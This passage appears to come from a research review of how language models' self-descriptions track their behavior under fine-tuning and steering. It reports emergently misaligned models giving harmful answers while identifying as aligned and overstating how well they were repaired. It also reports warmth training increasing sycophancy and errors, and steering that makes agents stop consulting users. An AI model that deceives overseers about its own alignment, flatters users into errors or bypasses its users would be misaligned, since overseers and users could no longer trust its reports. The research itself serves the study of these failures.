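The main evidence that self-reports and behavior can change together comes from fine-tuning. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples that always chose a risky option over a safe one. The examples never described the model as risk-seeking or labeled an option as risky. Yet *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a trained model, asked about its predisposition in choosing between lotteries, answered "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also reports that a model trained to write insecure code could state that its code was insecure.

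Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated these designs with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. For example, they asked the model whether it preferred risk or safety, and where it stood on a scale from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). After training on risky choices, all of the answers matched the trained behavior. The share was 82 to 85% after training on insecure code, and 56 to 72% after training to maneuver another player into saying a secret word.

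In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could report something more precise. They made up 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights from −100 to 100 for five features, such as ceiling height. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing the models the weights. They then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights each model actually used. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighing each feature.

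The models' reported weights correlated with their actual weights at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the untrained versions correlated with the same weights at .10 and −.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to about .75, even for decision-makers whose weights had not appeared in those examples.

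These correlations are much higher than those for Big Five scores and behavior in unedited models. This may be partly because the weights covered a wide range by design, whereas the traits varied little in Han and colleagues' earlier experiment.

### Does the model inspect itself?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* argues that Betley and colleagues' result requires privileged access, meaning that the model draws on information about its own internal workings. Plunkett and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that training a model to take risks may also train it to call itself risk-seeking without inspecting its internal workings.

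Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a mechanism that could change both questionnaire answers and behavior. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices, and the training added nearly the same direction to the activations for every word, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. When they trained a single steering vector on the choices instead of fine-tuning, the model described its attitude to risk correctly. For a model trained to choose safely, the words most closely associated with the added direction included "cautious" and "lowering".

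Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the model already has an internal concept of risk, which it uses both to make choices and to describe itself. Training would then strengthen this concept, changing both the choices and the self-descriptions. This would explain why self-reports and choices change together without the model observing its own choices.

This seems to conflict with Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, who found that vectors for risky choices and for self-reported risk were nearly at right angles. But that is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it appears, because training can produce vectors that serve the same purpose and still have little similarity. Wang and colleagues found this on a different task when they repeated the training with new random seeds.

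A better test is to apply a vector and measure what changes. Bozoukov and colleagues applied vectors from the risk training to a model and then asked it about its code. Only 18 to 22% of its answers fitted the insecure-code behavior. When they instead applied vectors from the insecure-code training and asked about risk, 10 to 11% of the answers fitted the risk behavior. Changes in self-description therefore seem to stay close to the trained behavior, at least for these two behaviors.

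### Models trained into harmful behavior

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tests whether models' descriptions of themselves change along with their behavior.

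Researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then retrained them on correct versions. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' answers were and how the models rated themselves. Both scales run from 0 to 1, and both averages were below .1 before this training.

| | After harmful training | After corrective training |
|---|---|---|
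| Trivia: measured harm | .71 | .43 |
| Trivia: self-rated harm | .62 | .14 |
| Code: measured harm | .39 | .24 |
| Code: self-rated harm | .36 | .23 |

Across all 15 model versions, the rank correlation between self-rated and measured harm was .79. But the self-ratings overstated how well the corrective training worked. In the trivia models, self-rated harm fell by 77%, while measured harm fell by only 39%. Much of this gap came from the two smaller models, since the largest one's measured harm fell from .80 to .18. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the smaller models were nearly repaired.

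The harmful training also changed self-ratings that had no obvious connection to it. Models rated themselves as more evil, dishonest, unhelpful and feared, as well as more harmful and misaligned. The average of the six ratings rose from .04 to .53. Wrong trivia answers have nothing to do with being feared, so the change spread from some self-ratings to others. However, all six ratings contrast a good assistant with a bad one, so they may reflect a single overall judgment more than six separate traits.

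### The same harm with opposite self-descriptions

How well a model's self-description matches its behavior depends on the training data. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six sets of harmful examples. They then asked each version whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI or one of a misaligned AI. The last column gives the share of test questions on which at least one of ten answers was harmful.

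| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports or medical advice | 96 to 100% | 87 to 93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |

The version trained on security advice gave harmful answers to the most questions, yet it always identified with the aligned AI. The versions split the same way when they judged their own answers. Weckauff and colleagues showed each version one of its harmful answers next to an alternative. The version trained on financial advice picked its own answer 99% of the time, while the version trained on insecure code picked its own only 14% of the time. When its own answer was harmless, the insecure-code version picked it 97% of the time.

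Making a model choose between two descriptions hides a partial shift. The three versions that always chose the aligned description scored between .28 and .41 on a graded self-assessment, up from .04 before training. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code averaged .36 on a similar measure, so the experiments agree better than the 0% suggests. A developer who wants to detect a change should therefore ask a graded question and compare the answer with the one the model gave before training.

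Weckauff and colleagues suggest that training on harmful advice strengthens a malicious character that the model learned from its original training text. The model would then answer questions about its alignment as that character would, without inspecting itself. For the versions that still described themselves favorably, the researchers suggest that training strengthened the traits behind harmful behavior but not those behind self-description. This second suggestion mostly restates the result and doesn't explain why training on legal advice should have a different effect from training on medical advice.

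Their preliminary analysis of the models' internals doesn't explain it either. The directions for harmful behavior and self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every version, including those with accurate self-descriptions.

### Why prompts and training can give different results

Both sets of findings can be true because prompting and training change different things. A model prompted with a persona can match its questionnaire answers to the persona's description without changing how it responds to a moral dilemma. Training a model on risky choices has to change whatever in the model produces those choices, and its self-description may depend on that too.

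Each of these outcomes occurs in the experiments. For risk, adding one vector is enough to change both choices and self-description. Training may work this way for a broad trait such as agreeableness, or in the long assistant training that companies give their models, but this is conjecture. The models that behaved harmfully but identified as aligned show that training doesn't always work this way.

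The better match after training could be due to narrower questions rather than the training itself. Han and colleagues used prompts and paired a broad trait with a behavior it might influence, while the studies of risk and insecure code used training and asked about the same behavior they had trained.

Two experiments would help separate these explanations. Researchers could train a model to defer to users and then measure its Big Five agreeableness, or tell a model in its prompt that it is risk-seeking and record its lottery choices. If the trained model's agreeableness stays the same and the prompted model takes more risks, then how specific the question is matters more than whether the trait was changed by training or prompting.

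Without special training, models seem to be poor at predicting how their own behavior differs from that of other models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. Their predictions correlated at only .04 with the measured rates across situations. The same models' predictions about capable AI agents in general correlated better, at .16. Similarly, *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls models' awareness of their trained behaviors unreliable unless they are trained to report them.

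Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models, each on records of its own behavior. The models got better at predicting the kind of behavior in the records, but the training also changed that behavior, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. A developer who trains a model to describe itself accurately would have to measure its behavior again afterward.

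## Do behavioral side effects follow the questionnaire's factors?

Behavioral side effects follow the questionnaire's factors only loosely. Personality questionnaires count being organized and being productive as parts of conscientiousness, so if side effects followed the factors closely, steering a model to be less organized would also make it less productive. When Liu and colleagues steered models on narrow behaviors like these, the questionnaires' groupings often didn't match the model's internal directions, and those directions poorly predicted which behaviors would change together. Human trait correlations predicted the side effects of training somewhat better than chance, but with large errors, including the wrong sign for cooperation.

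### Twenty facets turned into choices

A facet is a narrower part of a trait, such as organization within conscientiousness. The 20 behavioral patterns in Liu and colleagues' 3,200 scenarios are facets from five questionnaires: three of conscientiousness, four of honesty-humility, five of risk-taking, five of impulsivity and three of compliance with other people. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 160 scenarios for each facet. One describes thirty jumbled spice jars in a kitchen cabinet. Option A is to leave them and rummage, and option B is to throw out the duplicates and shelve the rest alphabetically. Each option includes a reason to like it, so that neither looks lazy or foolish.

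The models also answered the 137 original questionnaire items for these facets. The researchers put both results on a scale from 0 to 100, where the behavioral score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model chose the option that expresses the facet. The two scores differed by 22.7 points on average, and by at least 40 in a fifth of the comparisons. The widest gap, 47.5 points, was on negative urgency, the tendency to act rashly when upset. Models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were in the scenarios, so flattering self-description can't explain all of the mismatch.

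To steer a facet, Liu and colleagues used a separate set of 40 situations, each with a written rationale for option A and another for option B. They averaged the difference in activations between the A and B rationales and scaled the resulting steering vector to length 1. A positive multiple of this vector pushes the model toward A, and a negative one pushes it toward B. On average over seven models and all 20 facets, the models chose A 21.3% of the time without steering, 82.7% with the positive multiple and 9.6% with the negative one.

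### Which facets share a direction?

The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely their directions match, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for right angles to −1 for opposite directions. If a model's internal directions followed the questionnaires, facets of one trait would have high cosines with one another and low ones with everything else. Among the examples that Liu and colleagues report from Llama-3.1-8B, only the risk facets show this pattern.

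| Pair of facets | Same questionnaire? | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking in different areas of life | yes | .44 to .87 |
| Organization and productiveness | yes | .03 |
| Fairness and greed avoidance | yes | .02 |
| Sincerity and social acceptance | no | .54 |

The researchers explain this pattern by what each behavior involves. The risk facets all describe a willingness to take risks, whether with money, health, ethics, recreation or relationships. Flattering someone for gain and going along with others for approval both involve adjusting what one says to win another person's regard, although the first comes from an honesty questionnaire and the second from a compliance scale. Most facets were only weakly related, with a median absolute cosine of .13, and only eight of the 190 pairs exceeded .50.

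The low figures within conscientiousness and honesty-humility may partly reflect how the researchers wrote the examples. Their instructions for each facet excluded neighboring motives. For example, a rationale for doing the bare minimum could not be about dodging responsibility, and one for leaving things in a mess could not be about laziness. In people, organized and productive behavior may go together because of such shared motives. Vectors from less filtered examples might overlap more, so the cosine of .03 doesn't show that the two facets are separate in the model's ordinary use.

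### Steering one facet and measuring another

A low cosine between two facets' vectors suggests that steering one facet should not affect the other. Liu and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by applying each facet's vector to the scenarios of three other facets: the one with the most similar vector, one with a middling cosine, and the one whose vector was closest to a right angle. The table shows how many percentage points the share of A choices moved between the negative and positive multiples of the vector.

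| Vector applied to the scenarios | Average cosine with the facet's own vector, ignoring signs | Movement in choices |
|---|---|---|
| The facet's own | 1 | 77.9 |
| Another facet's, most similar | .48 | 63.0 |
| Another facet's, middling | .14 | 28.0 |
| Another facet's, near a right angle | .01 | 42.8 |
| A random direction | about 0 | 9.1 |

The other facets' vectors moved choices by 63, 28 and 43 points, whereas movement proportional to the cosine would have been about 37, 11 and 1 points. The most similar vectors caused the most spillover, but those near a right angle still had more than half the effect of the facet's own vector. With only 20 pairs in each group, the difference between 28 and 43 could be chance. Across all 60 pairs, cosine and movement correlated at .38, so the cosine accounted for about 14% of the variation in spillover. The cosine also predicted direction poorly, since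 choices reversed in only two of the eight pairs with cosines below −.05.

Random directions pushed the activations just as far, but their median effect was zero, so the spillover from other facets' vectors isn't just the result of disturbing the model.

The angle between two vectors can also overstate spillover. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" correlated at .60, but steering with the nervous vector changed carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness. Human trait correlations would have predicted the direction of this effect, since anxious people tend to be less conscientious, but not its size.

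Even success on the target trait is hard to predict from a vector's simplest properties. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, deception and talking like a pirate. The separation between the positive and negative examples correlated at only −.045 with how strongly the steered model showed the behavior. The steered model also often failed to address the question, a side effect that no personality factor covers. Its answers averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance, compared with about 80 when the researchers used prompts instead.

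### How unrelated vectors can change the same choice

Some simple geometry shows how vectors at right angles can have the same effect. Suppose a model favors option A more strongly the further its activations lie along some direction *g*, also of length 1. Adding a steering vector *v* with coefficient *c* then changes its preference by

c · cos(v, g)

Each vector's effect depends on its angle with *g*, not its angle with the other vectors. If several vectors are perpendicular to one another, their squared cosines with *g* add up to at most 1, so two such vectors can each have a cosine of .71 with *g*, and twenty can each have one of .22. A random direction in the 4,096-dimensional activations of one layer of Llama-3.1-8B typically has a cosine of about .016 with *g*. Twenty perpendicular vectors could therefore each push the choice about 14 times as hard as a random one. The real model is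 more complicated because later layers transform the activations before it chooses.

It is unclear what *g* would be, but it could be a weakening of the model's usual carefulness. Option A was always what Liu and colleagues call the risky course, such as leaving a mess, taking an unfair gain or giving in to pressure. Llama-3.1-8B chose it only about a quarter of the time without steering, so any vector that made the model less careful would raise the share of A choices for many facets at once. A preference for the letter A would do the same. That explanation is less likely because the situations used to create the vectors had no lettered options, but repeating the test with the options swapped would check it.

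The experiment doesn't directly test the forecast from the questionnaires, because the researchers didn't report separately how much changing one facet of a trait changed its other facets. We know only that facets of the same trait often didn't share a direction, and that sharing a direction explained little of the spillover.

### The same choice for different reasons

Counting choices can mislead about what has changed. In one organization scenario, the model has recipes scattered over websites, screenshots and index cards. Without steering, it gathers them into one place. With the organization vector, it leaves them scattered because it says a single binder or app is "too structured". With the sensation-seeking vector, which is nearly orthogonal to the organization vector, it also leaves them scattered, but because it says it enjoys the hunt as a "culinary thrill-seeker". By the count of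 choices, the sensation-seeking vector has made the model less organized. But nothing in the model's reason suggests that it would also keep untidy accounts or meeting notes.

A count can also miss a change in the model's stated reasons. In an obedience scenario, a group of friends has agreed to visit three museums, but the traveler would rather explore some cafés. The unsteered model picks the cafés and gives tiredness as the reason. When steered with a vector for positive urgency, the tendency to act rashly when excited, it still picks the cafés but cites a "raw, unbridled energy". The choice is the same, so the count shows no spillover, even though the reason has changed from tiredness to impulse.

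The reasons also depended on which text the researchers used to build the vector. Liu and colleagues made a second set of vectors from descriptions of the actions instead of the rationales, and the two vectors for the same facet had an average cosine similarity of only .37. In one scenario, a student who needs a recommendation letter reads a professor's weak draft. When steered with the action-based insincerity vector, the model said it would give honest feedback and then wrote "You're a genius". A score based only on the stated option would have counted this response as sincere.

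A model's stated reason may not have caused its choice. In Ferraz and colleagues' ultimatum games, responders' justifications changed much more than their decisions. But users read the reasons as well as the recommendation, so a change in the reasons is also a side effect.

### Five vectors and one habit of asking

Steering vectors for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference all made an AI agent ask its user for help less often. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, gave Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B tools for searching the web, running code, reading and writing files, and asking the user a question, then ran it on 50 scenarios under each steering setting. No two vectors had a cosine similarity above .09, but most of them act at different layers, where such comparisons mean little.

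To see how specific each vector was, Yap divided its effect on its own trait by its largest effect on any other:

specificity ratio = |effect on the target trait| / largest |effect on another trait|

The persistence vector changed persistence by .52 standard deviations and autonomy by 1.29, so its ratio is .52/1.29, or .40. A ratio above 1 would mean that a vector affected its own trait most.

| Vector | Effect on its own trait | Largest effect on another trait | Specificity ratio |
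|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | .94 | 1.00 | .94 |
| Tool use | .62 | .68 | .91 |
| Deference | −.52 | .75 | .69 |
| Persistence | −.52 | 1.29 | .40 |
| Risk-taking | .40 | 1.29 | .31 |

No ratio reaches 1, and Yap concludes that the five traits mostly reflect whether the agent acts or asks. But the ratio ignores signs, so it doesn't show two odd results: the persistence vector made the agent stop sooner, and the deference vector made it less deferential. The deference vector came from prompts about following instructions literally and not challenging them, which might well make an agent ask fewer questions.

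The measures also overlap. An agent scores 1 for autonomy if it never asks the user anything and 1 for deference if it asks at least once, so the two scores always move in opposite directions. All five scores come from the same record of tool calls and turns. If the agent runs code instead of asking a question, that one decision can raise its scores for autonomy, tool use and risk-taking and lower its score for deference.

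Yap acknowledges the mirror image but is only partly right that the other measures show the same pattern. Without the autonomy and deference scores, the ratio rises from .91 to 1.38 for the tool-use vector and from .40 to 1.11 for the persistence vector. For the risk-taking vector, it rises to .82, which is still below 1.

Another problem is that an agent that does nothing gets the maximum autonomy score. The persistence and risk-taking vectors had the largest effects on that score, but they mostly stopped the agent from asking and didn't significantly increase its use of other tools. The vectors for autonomy, tool use and deference did make the agent act instead of asking, but in different ways. The autonomy vector raised running code from 0 to 48% of tool calls, whereas 88% of the calls with the tool-use vector were web searches.

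The risk-taking vector also shows that a direction can predict a trait without producing it. It comes from the same layer as the tool-use vector, and both distinguished high from low examples, explaining 79 to 80% of the variation. But only the tool-use vector made the agent more active.

Human trait correlations would have been little help in forecasting these results. Persistence is part of conscientiousness in questionnaires, which gives no reason to expect a persistence vector to stop an agent from consulting its user. Yap compares the shared pattern to the general factor that some analyses find behind the Big Five. A general factor might lead someone to expect the traits to move together, but not to expect that they would all affect asking for help.

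### Training a model to be warm

A developer who wants a less curt assistant could train it on warmer replies. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this with five models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content, and fine-tuned the models on the rewrites. They then tested the models on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

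The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London. About two thirds of that gap was there without the false belief, so the warm models were less accurate in general as well as more sycophantic. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness but no false belief.

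Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same replies, and those models' error rates stayed about the same or fell. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. They also did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on a test of general knowledge. A developer who checked only refusals and these tests could have missed the errors.

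Asking for warmth in the system prompt had similar but weaker and less consistent effects. Han and colleagues' agreeable personas likewise had a small effect on sycophancy. So a quick trial with a prompt could underestimate the effects of training.

Human trait correlations would have predicted only part of this result. Human studies link agreeableness to more sycophancy, which matches what Ibrahim and colleagues found. Those studies provide no obvious prediction for errors about trivia or medicine, since no Big Five trait corresponds to getting facts right. Someone who used honesty as the nearest trait might even have expected warmth to improve accuracy, because desirable traits tend to correlate positively in models' questionnaire answers.

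Ibrahim and colleagues did expect the trade-off, but they based this on research on conversation. People who want to seem warm often soften hard truths and tell white lies, so models may learn from human text that warm wording goes with accommodating answers. That research concerns how a person behaves when trying to be warm, whereas a trait correlation compares warm people with cold ones. Warm people could be more honest than cold people overall and still tell white lies when comforting a friend.

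### Training one trait and measuring the rest

Researchers have also looked for ways to anticipate such changes for traits other than warmth. According to Liu and colleagues, *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) found directions in the activations for traits such as sycophancy, malice and hallucination, and used them to monitor and steer those traits. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether side effects are predictable, using 24 traits and three models.

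The researchers tried to raise each trait by up to four methods: a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. A judge model then scored the edited model's answers on all 24 traits. Across the successful runs, the other traits moved on average about a quarter as far as the target trait. Changes are measured in standard deviations, on a scale that stretches differences near the top and bottom of the judge's range.

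To forecast side effects from human psychology, Hunter and colleagues matched the models' traits to human ones, such as those in the Big Five and HEXACO. Claude Opus 5.5 then used published human correlations to predict the effect of each trait on every other. The table compares this forecast of fine-tuning's side effects with other forecasts. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a forecast ranked all the side effects correctly, from the largest decrease to the largest increase.

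| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in the other two models | .71 |
| Average side effect of training other traits in the same model | .58 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | .58 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral examples | .34 |
| Human trait correlations | .32 |
| The model's own prediction | .24 |

Human correlations therefore have some value for predicting side effects, but the effects of training on neutral examples, which targeted no trait, predicted them equally well. The average side effect of training other traits was a much better predictor, even though it ignores which trait the developer is changing. Fine-tuning seems to push each model in a characteristic direction, whatever the target trait. Qwen3.5-9B drifted back toward its base model. It tended to show less care for the user and refuse fewer harmful requests.

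The human forecast predicted that models trained to cooperate would become kinder, but their agreeableness and care for the user each fell by .52. The models also became more punitive (+.62) and more willing to help users harm others (+.84). For a developer, predicting the wrong direction is a more serious error than getting only the size wrong, because it would make a harmful side effect look like a benefit.

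Forecasts from correlations also failed when training had a much larger effect in one direction than the other, because a correlation predicts the same effect whichever of the two traits is trained. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by .59, close to the predicted .60. Training for narcissism should have lowered honesty and humility by the same amount, but it lowered them by only .08.

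Side effects had some structure of their own. Hunter and colleagues ran a factor analysis on 19 of the traits, treating each edited version of a model as a separate respondent, and found three factors that were similar in all three models. One grouped agreeableness with care for the user, and another grouped cooperation with honesty and rule-based ethics. These groupings may help explain the surprising result for cooperation, if the training taught models to keep to rules and agreements more than to be kind.

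Sycophancy loaded on the remaining factor, together with narcissism, risk-taking and power-seeking. A developer relying on these factors would not have expected warmth training to increase sycophancy, but it did in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. So even factors derived from models' own behavior may not carry over to a different training set or a different test of the same trait.

Comparing activations didn't solve the problem either. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues measured how training for each of 24 traits shifted a model's activations on neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosines, largely because every training run shifted the activations partly in the same direction. After they removed that common shift, the shifts for traits that should have been opposites were no more opposed than those for random pairs of traits.

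The evidence is weakest for the edit in the developer's example. Fine-tuning on 50 agreeable replies didn't make either of the two assistant-trained models noticeably more agreeable, so Hunter and colleagues left those runs out of the analysis. They also ran each training setup only once, and they note that examples written for one trait usually hint at other traits. Some of the spillover may therefore come from the examples and could change if a developer wrote new ones.

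The forecast of .32 also comes from Claude's interpretation of correlations in people. Hunter and colleagues didn't give the models personality questionnaires, so a forecast from the models' own self-reports could be more or less accurate.
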